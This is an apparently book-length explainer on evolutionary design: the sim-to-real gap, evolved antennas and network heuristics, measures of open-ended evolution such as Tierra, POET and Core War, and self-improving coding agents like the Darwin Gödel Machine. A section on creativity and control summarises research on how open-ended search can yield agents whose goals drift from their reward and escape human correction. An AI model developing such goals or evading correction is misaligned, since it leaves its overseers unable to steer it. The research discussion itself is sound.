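Designs evolved in a simulator do not depend on a particular room, but they do depend on the simulator. The reality gap is the difference between how a design performs in simulation and in reality. It can be large even if the simulator has no bugs for the search to exploit, because every simulator simplifies the physical world.

Suppose a robot has to travel 1 metre along a corridor and then turn, and the simulated robot always moves at 0.1 metres per second. A controller that turns after ten seconds gets a perfect score without using its sensors. A real robot whose speed varies by 10% would turn anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1 metres along the corridor, and might hit a wall. If the simulator chose a different speed for each trial, a controller that relied on timing would often fail, and selection would favour controllers that detect the opening in the wall.

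In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey evolved neural networks to control a simulated Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot with infrared and light sensors. They based the simulation on measurements of the real robot and varied the amount of noise in it. Networks that evolved with about the real amount of noise behaved much the same on the robot as in simulation. Those that evolved with too little or too much noise transferred less well. Too much noise can do harm because a controller may come to depend on it, for example if random jolts free the robot from corners.

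*Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* similarly recommends using data from the physical robot, adding noise to both sensors and motors, and calibrating the simulator against tests on the robot. But critics pointed out that for complicated robots, a simulator made this carefully might run so slowly, or take so long to build, that evolving on the real robot would be quicker.

*Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) answers this objection with much simpler simulators. The designer models only the few features of the world that the task requires and varies them slightly from trial to trial. Everything else in the simulator varies so much that no controller can rely on it. A controller that scores well in every trial must therefore be using only the modelled features and must tolerate small errors in them.

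In one experiment, a Khepera robot performed a simple memory task. In another, a robot with a camera told a triangle from a square under very uneven lighting. Controllers that were reliable in simulation were also reliable on the real robots. But these are small tasks, and the method depends on the designer's choice of features. If the simulator leaves out something that matters, such as a slippery floor, the noise may not make up for the omission.

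Thompson proposed much the same remedy for circuits, which was to test each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. The chips could run in parallel, so evolution would take no longer. Thompson acknowledged that ten chips cannot cover every combination of conditions.

### An evolved antenna that flew

In March 2006, NASA launched the three small satellites of its Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission, which carried antennas designed by an evolutionary algorithm. The antenna looked like a mangled paper clip made of several bent wires. Engineers at NASA's Ames Research Center had evolved its shape in a simulator that calculates how wires send and receive radio waves.

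The antenna's shape is about as hard to explain as Thompson's circuit, yet the antenna was dependable enough to fly. One reason is that physicists know the equations for radio waves around a wire well, so the reality gap was small. The antenna also has no feedback loops or memory, so its response to a signal does not depend on what happened earlier. It only had to work at known frequencies and over a known range of directions. Engineers could build it and measure its performance over that whole range, then check that it would survive launch and the conditions in space.

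The tests gave engineers reason to trust the antenna only for the requirements it was tested against. When NASA changed the planned orbit during development, the satellites needed to send signals in different directions, and the existing evolved antennas were no longer suitable. The engineers changed the fitness function and evolved a replacement in less than a month. The mission lasted about three months, so it provides little evidence about long-term wear.

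An antenna for a phone would be harder to test in this way because the user's hand changes its surroundings. A program that controls a network is harder still, because there are far too many possible traffic patterns to test them all.

### Why selection leaves so much open

Selection acts only on the score, so it cannot distinguish between designs that differ only in situations the evaluator never tests. Suppose a control program has one yes-or-no output and ten yes-or-no inputs, which have 1,024 possible combinations. If the evaluator tests 1,000 of them, the program's answers to the other 24 do not affect its score. About 16.8 million (2²⁴) different behaviours would therefore get a perfect score.

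The untested answers may still be right. A short formula that fits 1,000 cases will often fit the rest, much as Thompson's circuit gave sensible answers for new tones. But this regularity comes from the encoding or the physics of the device, and selection does nothing to preserve it. Selection will favour a mutation that slightly improves one tested answer even if it ruins the 24 untested ones.

Readable structure is at a similar disadvantage. Engineers divide a system into parts and limit how the parts affect one another, because otherwise they could not work out what the whole would do. Thompson points out that evolution doesn't need these limits, since it selects changes by their measured effect. His encoding did not encourage separate modules, and the final circuit had feedback paths throughout. A user who wants a readable design has to reward readability or choose an encoding that allows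 only readable designs.

Evolved code is usually easier to inspect than an evolved circuit or the weights of a neural network. A programming language defines what each instruction does, whereas the effect of a cell in Thompson's circuit depended on its neighbours and on the temperature. A reader can also run one function by itself or follow a single value through the program. The billions of weights in a language model can't be examined piece by piece in this way, because one weight usually means little without the others. Code written by a language model also tends to follow human habits, such as naming variables and adding comments, although the comments can be wrong.

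This advantage shrinks as programs grow. AlphaEvolve's scheduling formula for Google fits on one line, but some of its mathematical programs are far longer. Code that depends on exact timing or on leftover data in memory also does things its text doesn't show. Even a readable rule can have surprising effects. An engineer can read one of GenAdapt's shorter formulas for link weights, but the weights move traffic, which changes the load and therefore the weights the formula gives next.

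### Keeping evolved code inside fixed limits

One way to make evolved code safer is to restrict what it can do. *From Intents to Algorithms* (Ojaghi, Vilalta and Muñoz, 2026) applies this to a transport network, which carries data between sites for many services. Each request specifies two sites, an amount of bandwidth, a maximum delay and a priority. In the paper's system, VERA-TN, the evolved code only assigns scores. One set of scores determines the order in which requests are considered, and another ranks the possible paths for each.

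A separate, fixed program called the allocator does everything else. It works through the requests in order and tries the paths for each one, starting with the highest-ranked path. It accepts a path only if every link on it has room, then updates its record of the load. Suppose a link has a capacity of 10 and already carries 6. If the evolved code puts a request for 5 units at the top of the list, the allocator still does not send it over that link, because the total would be 11.

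Ojaghi and colleagues prove that, whatever scores the evolved code produces, every accepted request gets exactly one valid path within its delay limit and no link exceeds its capacity. The proof depends on four assumptions, which the table lists with examples of how each could fail in a real network.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| No link is overloaded at the start | A fault has reduced a link's capacity, but the record is out of date |
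| Every listed path joins the right sites, has no loops and meets the delay limit | Queues add delay that the list does not include |
| The allocator accepts a path only if all its links have room | The allocator's own code contains a bug |
| The allocator finishes each update before anything else can change the record | Two requests for 3 units both find a load of 6 on a link with a capacity of 10, and together raise it to 12 |

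The proof would hold even if the scores were random, so it does not show that the decisions are good. Suppose two requests each need 6 units on an empty link with a capacity of 10, and their priorities are 1 and 5. If the evolved code puts the less important request first, the allocator accepts it and has to refuse the other. This breaks no limits but achieves only a fifth of the possible value.

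Quality therefore has to be measured. Ojaghi and colleagues compared several methods on 150 held-out cases in a simulated network with 28 sites. The value of a solution is the total priority of the requests it accepts, and the exact solver finds the highest possible value.

| Method | Average share of the highest value | Cases with the highest value | Median time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
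| Shortest path, in order of arrival | 80.5% | 5.3% | 0.2 |
| Highest priority first | 94.0% | 20.0% | 0.4 |
| Best scores from random search | 95.2% | 26.7% | 1.6 |
| Best scores from evolution | 95.8% | 33.3% | 1.6 |
| Exact solver | 100% | 100% | 26.4 |

At this size, an operator who can wait 26 milliseconds has little reason to use the evolved scores. But larger networks can take the exact solver much longer. With a two-second limit, it proved its answer optimal in all five test cases with 56 sites, one of five with 112 sites, and none with 168.

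The results for new conditions are weaker. Training on broken links raised the average share of the highest value from 91.9% to 93.4% on held-out failures, but this difference could be due to chance. The evolved scores had evolved with up to four paths per request, and their share was slightly lower when they had 16 to choose from.

VERA-TN's design calls for a language model to write the scoring rules in a small language without loops or file access. The experiments used no language model, and evolution only adjusted ten numbers in a fixed rule. The proof would also cover generated rules, provided that the allocator stayed in control, but the experiments did not measure how good those rules would be.

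The main drawback of this approach is that it restricts what the evolved code can do. The code cannot create a path that is not on the list, split a request between two paths or slow one service to make room for another, so the search cannot find the best solution if it requires any of these.

### Searching for the inputs that cause failure

Another approach is to look for bad cases during the search. In *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs*, Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues (2025) worked on a heuristic, or fast approximate method, that Microsoft uses to route traffic. The heuristic sends every small demand along its shortest path and then finds the best routes for the large ones, which saves time because the second step handles fewer demands.

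The shortcut can carry much less traffic than the best routing. Suppose ten small demands of 0.5 units each have their shortest paths over a link with a capacity of 10, and one large demand of 10 units can use only that link. The shortcut gives the small demands 5 units of the link's capacity, which leaves 5 for the large one, so it carries 10 of the 15 units. If the small demands have another path with enough spare capacity, the best routing carries all 15. Random tests may never include such a case.

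Karimi and colleagues built Robusta, which starts with a tool called MetaOpt. MetaOpt takes mathematical descriptions of a heuristic and of the best possible solution, and searches for the traffic that makes the gap between them as large as possible. Robusta groups the bad cases by type and has a language model suggest how to fix each type. It then runs a search like FunSearch for each group, scoring the new programs on the bad cases. For traffic like the example above, the search produced a heuristic that deals with large demands first.

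Karimi and colleagues tested the resulting heuristics on 1,500 held-out cases for a 20-site network and repeated each experiment 20 times. Robusta's worst gap was 0.5% of the original heuristic's, compared with 14% for FunSearch. Robusta's average gap was also smaller, and its programs took about as long to run. On a 196-site network, heuristics developed on a smaller network reduced the worst gap from 46% to 27% without further changes.

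Robusta measured these gaps but did not prove an upper limit on them. MetaOpt had found bad cases only for the original heuristic, because it needs a mathematical description of each program it analyses and the language models could not write one for the new programs. The new programs may therefore have weaknesses of their own that the test cases do not reveal. An operator using several specialised heuristics must also either recognise which type of traffic has arrived or run them all and keep the best answer.

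Alizadeh, Namyar and colleagues (2026), in *Blackbox Performance Analysis of LLM-based Network Control*, avoid the need for a description. Their tool, LENS, only has to run the program and compare the result with the best solution. It changes the input step by step, using reinforcement learning to find changes that widen the gap between the two. They have not tried it on evolved programs, but the method would apply to any program they could run often enough. On the Microsoft heuristic, LENS found a gap as large as the worst case MetaOpt can prove, although it took longer than MetaOpt.

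Alizadeh and colleagues also tested LMTE, a traffic system based on a language model, which had scored more than 99.5% on held-out traffic. LENS found traffic for which LMTE carried less than the best routing would, and the shortfall was 57.5% of the network's total link capacity. When they limited the size of the demands to what had appeared in training, the shortfall was still about 15%.

Unlike MetaOpt's proof, a search of this kind can show only that the worst case is at least as bad as what it finds. With the same limits on demand, the best of the simpler search methods found a shortfall only about a third as large, so an operator relying on that method would have greatly underestimated the risk.

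## Evolution with no fixed end point, and how it is measured

LENS searched for harder traffic while the program it tested stayed the same. If someone repaired the program after each failure and restarted the search, the traffic and the program could both keep changing, and no program would be final. Open-ended evolution is meant to continue in this way.

Selection does not need a target score. If programs copy themselves in a shared memory, those that copy more often leave more descendants, even though nobody scores them. Bedau and Packard (1992), in *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life*, call this intrinsic adaptation. Whether a design is good depends on the surrounding population, which changes as it evolves. The experimenter sets only the rules of the world and has no best score at which to stop. Novelty search also drops the target, but it still scores each candidate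 by how unusual its behaviour is.

### Three definitions

Under the loosest definition, a process is open-ended if, however long an observer has watched, something new to that observer will eventually appear. A program that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on forever could meet this definition, and so could a television showing random noise, because no screen is likely to repeat.

*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) describes another definition, modelled on biological evolution, that requires diversity and a step-by-step increase in complexity. Whether a system meets it depends on how complexity is measured. If complexity means the length of the shortest description, random noise scores highest, because it has no description much shorter than itself. Counting the parts an organism needs gives noise a score of zero, but a parasite that evolves a new way of life by losing parts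 then scores lower than its ancestors.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, require a system's products to be both novel and learnable to an observer. The observer sees the first t products and predicts a later one, number T. Writing ℓ(t, T) for the expected error, the two conditions are

novel: for every t and every T > t, some later T′ has ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T)

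learnable: for every t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T)

Suppose an engineer who has seen ten aircraft designs tries to predict later ones, with an expected error of 4 for design 20 and 6 for design 30. Design 30 is harder to predict than design 20, as novelty requires. If the expected error for design 20 falls to 3 after the engineer sees five more designs, the engineer is also learning.

The noisy television fails the novelty condition because once the observer knows every dot is random, later screens are no harder to predict than earlier ones. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the learnability condition. Hughes and colleagues add that the same aircraft designs would be novel but not learnable for a mouse, and learnable but not novel for an alien who knew far more about flight.

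Taken literally, the conditions are very strict. If the observer learned nothing about later products from even one product, the second condition would fail. Nobody can watch an endless sequence, so Hughes and colleagues also allow open-endedness over a limited time. They estimate that AdA, an agent that learned tasks in a simulated 3D world, was open-ended for about a month of training, because its novelty then began to level off. They also count the Go program AlphaGo as open-ended, although its goal of winning never changed.

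*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses the label "open-ended" even more loosely, applying it to a system because one of its coding agents can rewrite itself. But the system runs for 100 steps and returns the program that scored highest on a fixed set of test problems, so it has an end point.

### Parasites in Tierra

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, tried to start open-ended evolution with a single self-copying program of 80 instructions. He placed it in Tierra, a simulated computer with memory for 60,000 instructions. Each program could write only to its own memory but could read and run its neighbours' code. When the memory was about 80% full, a routine called the reaper began removing programs, most often old ones and those that made errors. Random bit flips introduced variation.

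Ray designed the machine language so that mutated programs would often still run. A program finds a place in its code by searching for a short pattern instead of using a numerical address. The ancestor marked its copying routine with 1100 and its end with 1110. Flipping one bit turns the first pattern into the second, so a program with this mutation measures itself as 45 instructions long and copies only that much. Its offspring has no copying routine, but when it searches for one, it can find and run a neighbour's.

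This parasite had an advantage because Ray had set up the run to favour small programs. But when hosts became scarce, its searches failed, and these errors moved it closer to deletion by the reaper. The numbers of hosts and parasites then rose and fell in cycles, and further adaptations followed.

| Program | Instructions | How it reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Copied itself |
| Parasite | 45 | Ran a host's copying routine |
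| Resistant host | 79 | Copied itself and kept the first parasites out |
| New parasite | 51 | Got past the resistance |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Made parasites that ran its code copy it instead |
| Social program | 61 | Copied itself only with similar programs next to it |
| Cheater | 27 | Slipped between social programs and took over their processors |

Ray had not specified any of these strategies. Parasites could also preserve diversity. With mutation switched off, a community of 20 host sizes shrank to eight. When Ray added the 45-instruction parasite, 16 sizes survived, including the parasite.

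The early burst of new strategies did not continue. In long runs that favoured neither large nor small programs, sizes stayed near 80 for 178 million to 1.44 billion executed instructions, then jumped to between 400 and 800 within one or two million instructions. Ray saw no further substantial change in size after that, although the communities kept alternating between long quiet periods and chaotic ones.

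Ray did not establish why, but copying errors are one possible cause. At his usual rates, an 80-instruction program had an error about once in 12 to 31 copies, while a 1,000-instruction program had up to one error in every copy. Two communities died out after their programs grew past 700 instructions, and Ray suspected that hardly any of those programs could still copy themselves accurately. But that size can't have been an absolute limit, because one run that favoured large programs produced some with more than 23,000 instructions.

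The world's simplicity probably mattered too. Programs competed only for memory and processor time, and their only task was to get copied. Once they had found the main ways of exploiting one another's code, the world itself posed no new problems.

### Problems that evolve with their solvers

POET, which Rui Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, evolves the problems as well. It pairs simulated two-legged walkers with obstacle courses:

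```
start with one easy course and one walker
repeat:
    make slightly changed copies of existing courses
    keep new ones that are neither too easy nor too hard
    train each walker on its own course
    try walkers on other courses
    if a visitor does better than the resident, copy it there
```

The transfers matter because a walker that stays on one course can get stuck with a poor way of moving. For example, a walker may learn to shuffle along flat ground on its knees. A copy moved to a course with low obstacles has to stand up to get over them, and it may then beat the shuffler when it returns to the flat course. According to Hughes and colleagues, POET's walkers eventually solved courses that walkers trained directly on them could not.

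Hughes and colleagues also explain that POET would run out of novelty because its encoding can describe only certain kinds of terrain. Once the walkers can cross all of them, no harder course remains. Co-evolution can therefore postpone the levelling off seen in Tierra, but the problem encoding still sets a limit.

### An arms race in Core War

Evolving programs can also compete, so that each one's problem is to beat the others. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, studied this in Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors share a circular memory and try to make one another crash. Ray had thought such programs were unlikely to evolve, because random changes to ordinary machine code nearly always break it. Genetic programming later produced some good warriors, mostly for small memories. Kumar and colleagues instead used a language model, GPT-4.1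 mini, to write the changes.

The name refers to the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which says that species must keep evolving just to keep up with other species that are also evolving. In each round, the system evolves a new warrior against the champions of earlier rounds, which stay fixed. Within each round, it uses MAP-Elites, with cells defined by the number of parallel processes a warrior starts and the amount of memory it reaches.

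Each battle has one point per warrior, spread evenly over its length, and the warriors still running at each moment split the points equally. If one of two warriors crashes at step 20,000 of an 80,000-step battle, each gets 0.25 points for the first quarter. The survivor gets the remaining 1.5, for a total of 1.75. A warrior therefore gains by surviving and by eliminating its opponent early.

Kumar and colleagues first ran one round of evolution against each of 294 human-written warriors. For 89.1% of these opponents, at least one evolved warrior won. The best of eight direct answers from the language model beat only 22.1%, but this compares eight answers with 294 searches of 1,000 iterations each. The evolved warriors were specialists, and on average each beat or drew with only 27.9% of the human-written ones.

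Kumar and colleagues then ran many rounds from 96 different starting warriors. Scores against changing opponents can't show whether warriors are improving, so they also tested the warriors against a fixed set of 317 human-written ones. On average, warriors from later rounds beat or drew with a larger share of this set. One evolved warrior beat 80% of human-written warriors and drew with another 4%.

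Testing new warriors against older opponents also reduced cycles, in which warrior A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A champion that faces only its predecessor can win by returning to an old strategy. When Kumar and colleagues increased the number of past opponents from one to ten, the number of cycles fell by 77%.

These results are better evidence for robustness than for endless novelty. Behaviour became more alike across independent runs, but the trend was weak and appeared only when Kumar and colleagues combined many runs. The pressure to change also fades, because the second opponent makes up half of the field but the tenth only a tenth. Kumar and colleagues suggest letting many warriors evolve at once, which would keep the opponents changing.

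### Measuring evolutionary activity

Most artificial worlds have no set of human opponents to test against. Bedau and Packard's measure instead records whether new components, such as genes, stay in use:

1. Give every component a counter that starts at zero.
2. Add one whenever an organism uses the component. Offspring inherit the count, but a mutation resets it to zero.
3. Choose a threshold, u₀, that useless components rarely reach before they disappear.
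4. At each time t, calculate P(t, u), the share of components with a count of at least u.
5. Measure how steeply P falls at the threshold. This is the activity, A(t).

With whole-number counts, the last step becomes

A(t) = P(t, u₀) − P(t, u₀ + 1)

which is the share of components whose count is exactly u₀.

Later versions of the method add a neutral control run with matching births, deaths and mutations. Organisms in this run reproduce and die at random, so components persist only by chance. If, for example, no count in the control run exceeds 3, a threshold of 4 excludes the chance persistence seen in that run.

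The table shows a population with three components. Each is used once per step unless it mutates. B mutates at step 2 into a useful new form, and C mutates at steps 3 and 6.

| Step | A | B | C | Share at 4 or more | Share at 5 or more | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
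| 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 7 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

The activity at step 6 comes from a real innovation, the new form of B, but the activity at step 4 comes from A, which was there from the start and never changed, so early readings need particular caution. Later versions also add up the counts, which gives 16 at step 8. That total can keep rising even when nothing new appears, because A's count goes up at every step.

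Bedau and Packard tested the measure on simulated bugs that searched for food. Moving used up the bugs' food, so a response that they kept using probably brought in at least as much food as it used. Where using a gene takes no resources, a useless gene can persist alongside a useful one and build up a high count.

The choice of component can also make the measure misleading. If crossover combines two old genes in a valuable new way, counters on single genes miss it. Counters on DNA with no function can show activity when nothing useful has changed. A mutation that recreates an existing gene gets a fresh counter, so the measure counts the rediscovery as new.

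Researchers use these statistics to classify a system's adaptive evolution as absent, bounded or unbounded. Alastair Channon reported that his system Geb was the first autonomous artificial system to qualify as unbounded. He concluded that it was prudent to look next for weaknesses in the test, and identified two.

### Change, novelty, complexity and ecology

The MODES toolbox, published by Emily Dolson and colleagues in 2019, replaces the single measure with four. It first discards types that leave no lasting descendants and ignores parts of a genome that do not affect fitness.

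Suppose three successive checks find types A and B, then A and C, then all three. At the last check, A makes up half the population, and B and C make up a quarter each. A, B and C have 12, 15 and 20 instructions that affect fitness, respectively.

| Measure | What it records | Value at the last check |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Types that the previous check did not find | 1 (B) |
| Novelty | Types that no earlier check found | 0 |
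| Complexity | Useful instructions in the most complex type | 20 |
| Ecology | Diversity of types, measured as entropy | 1.5 bits |

The entropy is −(½ log₂ ½ + ¼ log₂ ¼ + ¼ log₂ ¼) = 1.5. Separating change from novelty is useful because a population that cycles through the same few types keeps changing without producing anything new.

Each measure can mislead. If every distinct genome counts as a type, trivial variants produce endless novelty. Under this rule, eight equally common variants of one design also have an entropy of 3 bits, twice that of the example. Measured complexity can be too low when a program has two copies of an essential routine, because removing an instruction from either copy does no harm.

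*Digital Red Queen* gives a real example of why the description matters. Kumar and colleagues described each warrior once by its code and once by its results against human opponents. Across runs, the variety of results shrank while the variety of code stayed about the same, so measuring only the code would have missed the convergence.

### Creativity and control

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) argue in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* that open-ended search is harder to control than ordinary search because the designer influences its products only indirectly. Someone who hopes to evolve intelligence may reward only survival and reproduction. The resulting agents can then develop goals of their own, much as humans evolved desires that once aided reproduction but now use birth control to satisfy them without reproducing.

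Safety researchers usually treat such a gap between reward and goals as a danger. Ecoffet and colleagues think it may sometimes be desirable, since much of what people value, such as art and justice, goes beyond maximising reproduction. But humans are judging the process that shaped their own values, so their approval is weak evidence that other evolved agents would have goals that suit humans.

The biological evidence on control is mixed. Breeders made foxes tame in 30 generations, but the cane toads that people released in Australia to control a pest spread widely and had no effect on the pest. This suggests that control depends partly on keeping the power to choose which animals breed, since breeders could correct course in every generation but nobody could recall the toads.

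Ecoffet and colleagues propose testing control in small systems first. One test would copy a run partway through and continue each copy with different random numbers, to see how far the outcomes diverge. Another would ask novelty search to find as many behaviours as possible without trying any that crash into a wall. This is difficult because the search has to recognise a bad candidate before running it. They offer few firm recommendations because there was little evidence.

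Hughes and colleagues want research on safety and open-endedness to proceed together, while *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* puts safety before deployment. The latter paper adopts Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness because it helps to identify risks relative to an observer. However, under this definition, a system stops being open-ended to people if its products become too complex for them to learn from, even though it can keep running. The definition therefore excludes some of the systems that would be hardest to oversee.

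The case for accepting these risks is that further progress may require open-endedness. Hughes and colleagues argue that a superhuman intelligence must make discoveries that no human could. A model trained on fixed data cannot keep making such discoveries indefinitely, because an observer who had learned the data would eventually find nothing new in its output. To continue, the model would have to form hypotheses and test them against outside evidence. In 2024, they expected gains from simply training larger models on existing data to level off soon.

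AlphaEvolve's later results support the need for outside evidence, since its evaluators let a language model improve on published constructions. The results do not show that the search must be endless, because people chose each problem and wrote its scoring function. Hughes and colleagues count FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, as open-ended. If a search with a fixed scoring function can be open-ended, their claim is easier to accept but has less bearing on whether AI systems need to choose their own problems. POET does choose its own problems, but all of them are obstacle courses.

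## Programs that evolve their own code

Some newer systems apply the evolutionary loop to their own code, so that one improvement might help produce the next. POET and AlphaEvolve do not rewrite the programs that run their searches. The idea of a program evolving its own code is much older than the language models that now make it practical.

### From proof to tests

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine in 2003, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code when it finds a formal proof that the change would increase its expected reward. It can change any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs.

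According to Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines*, a Gödel machine's rewrites of its own code are globally optimal. Before making a change, the machine has to prove that making it now is better than continuing to search for a better one, so it can't get trapped by accepting a small gain too early. But the logician Kurt Gödel showed that some true statements have no proof within a given formal system, and the machine has to pass up any useful change whose benefit it cannot prove.

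If a program replaces its sorting routine with a faster one, a proof can show that the output stays the same and the number of steps falls. It is harder to prove that a new tool for running tests will improve a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that the tool may help one language model and hinder another. Proving that it helps would require a theory of how the model will behave, which nobody has.

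Earlier programs also changed themselves without proofs. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes EURISKO, a program from the 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules but relied on its user to discard the unproductive ones. In the 1990s, the success-story algorithm automated this judgement by undoing changes that did not lead to a higher long-term rate of reward.

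Recent systems test each new version on a set of tasks instead. Tests are practical, but they can mislead. Suppose a rewrite raises an agent's true success rate from 40% to 45%, and both versions attempt 60 tasks. If the results are independent, the new version will solve fewer tasks than the old one about a quarter of the time.

### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues' system, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), keeps an archive of coding agents instead of a single current version. Its loop is short:

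```
start the archive with one simple coding agent
repeat 80 times:
    choose a parent from the archive
    study the parent's test logs and describe a feature to add
    have the parent add the feature to a copy of its own code
    test the new agent on coding tasks
    if it runs and can still edit code, add it to the archive
```

An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has. In a simplified version, each agent's weight is its score divided by one more than its number of children. An agent that scores 50% and has four children gets a weight of 0.1, while one that scores 20% and has none gets 0.2, so the lower-scoring agent is twice as likely to be the next parent. Every agent in the archive keeps some chance of selection, which helps the search leave a deceptive peak.

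The diagnosis is written as a task description. The first agent could change a file only by overwriting the whole file, and one diagnosis was a task to add a tool for smaller edits. One later agent added editing by line number, with a check that cancels an edit if the first or last three lines of the file change too much. That check could also block a legitimate change to the top of a file. Another agent added a command that replaces a piece of text only if the text occurs exactly once. Many later improvements built on this agent.

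As in AlphaEvolve, testing happens in stages. On SWE-bench, where agents fix problems in existing Python projects, each new agent first attempts 10 tasks. Agents that can still edit code attempt 50 more. An agent continues to a total of 200 tasks only if it solves more than 40% of the first 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive.

A new agent enters the archive if it runs and can edit code. It does not have to beat its parent, so an unlucky test result doesn't eliminate it. In the SWE-bench run, only 41 of 80 agents (51.3%) could still edit code.

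The agents can change their tools, prompts and way of working, but not the language model's weights, the tests, the archive's rules or the method of choosing parents.

### Gains, reduced versions and transfer

The best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the success rate rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on a subset of 50 tasks and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The first agent scored about the same on both, so the subset was not easier for it. The best agent's lower score on the full benchmark suggests that it had partly overfitted to the 50 tasks or been lucky on them.

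Zhang and colleagues also tested three reduced versions.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive, always modify the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| First agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modify the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Removing the archive reduced performance the most. Without it, each new agent replaces the last, so one bad edit weakens the agent that makes all later edits. The fourth row isolates the effect of self-improvement, because the agent that makes the changes never improves. That version, with only a fixed agent and an archive, still achieved 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench, so self-improvement accounts for the other 11.

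Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its lead there is unlikely to be due to chance. The SWE-bench result comes from a single run, which took about two weeks and cost a lot in language model fees.

The improvements carried over to other models unevenly. The agent evolved on SWE-bench used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Zhang and colleagues switched the evolved agent and the first agent to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent solved 59.5% of the tasks and the first agent 19.0%. The agent evolved on Polyglot used o3-mini. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet it solved 33.3% of the tasks, against 32.0% for the first agent, and the gain was just as small with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A gain of about one point is weak evidence that the improvements are general, although Zhang and colleagues count both the SWE-bench and Polyglot results as support. Switching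 the first agent from o3-mini to Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its Polyglot score slightly more than the whole evolutionary run had.

The agent evolved on SWE-bench did well on Polyglot, solving 28.9% of the tasks. The agent evolved on Polyglot made a smaller gain on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, ran a DGM-style system with newer models and reached 56.7% on SWE-bench. Their method reached 71.0% with the same number of agents, close to the 71.8% of a leading system designed by people. The method picks two parents at a time, favouring agents that score well and solve unusual combinations of tasks, and lets each learn from the other's logs and code changes. Both evolved systems switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the last third of the run, so the comparison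 between them is fair, but the rise from the starting score of 20.0% partly reflects the better model.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The DGM favours parents with high scores on the assumption that a good coder will also be good at improving its own code. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. After each run, they compared every agent's own score with the best score among its descendants.

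In the DGM, the correlation between an agent's own score and its descendants' best score was 0.285 on SWE-bench and 0.383 on Polyglot. The corresponding values were 0.444 and 0.274 for SICA, another coding agent that edits its own code. SICA always has its best agent so far make the next change, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). Even at the highest correlation, 0.444, an agent's own score accounts for about a fifth of the variation in its descendants' best score.

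Wang and colleagues' alternative, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), evaluates an agent by its clade, which consists of the agent and all its descendants. The estimate is the share of tests that the whole clade has passed.

| | Own tests passed | Children's tests passed | Clade estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 30 of 60 (50%) | 20 of 80 | 50 of 140 (36%) |
| Agent B | 24 of 60 (40%) | 56 of 100 | 80 of 160 (50%) |

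A has the higher score, but HGM is more likely to modify B. HGM draws a random success rate for each clade from the range that the clade's results make plausible, then modifies the agent whose clade drew the highest rate. A clade with few tests has a wide range, so its agent still has a chance of being chosen. The ranges narrow as the budget runs out, which concentrates the search on the strongest clades.

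HGM also separates testing from modification. The DGM puts each new agent through a fixed batch of tests even if it fails the first nine, whereas HGM assigns one task at a time and can stop early. HGM makes a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 800 tests, this allows about 55 agents, which have had fewer than 15 tests each on average.

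The clade estimate correlated with the descendants' best score at 0.778 on SWE-bench and 0.626 on Polyglot. Wang and colleagues excluded the branch containing the best descendant from the estimate to avoid a circular comparison. These correlations give more weight to estimates based on more tests. Without the weighting, the SWE-bench figure falls to 0.512, not far above SICA's 0.444. HGM also gives more descendants to agents whose clades do well, and so more chances of producing a very good one, which may raise the correlation further.

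The three systems started from the same agent and had a budget of 800 tests.

| System | SWE-bench (60 tasks) | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 40.0% | | 20.3% | |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

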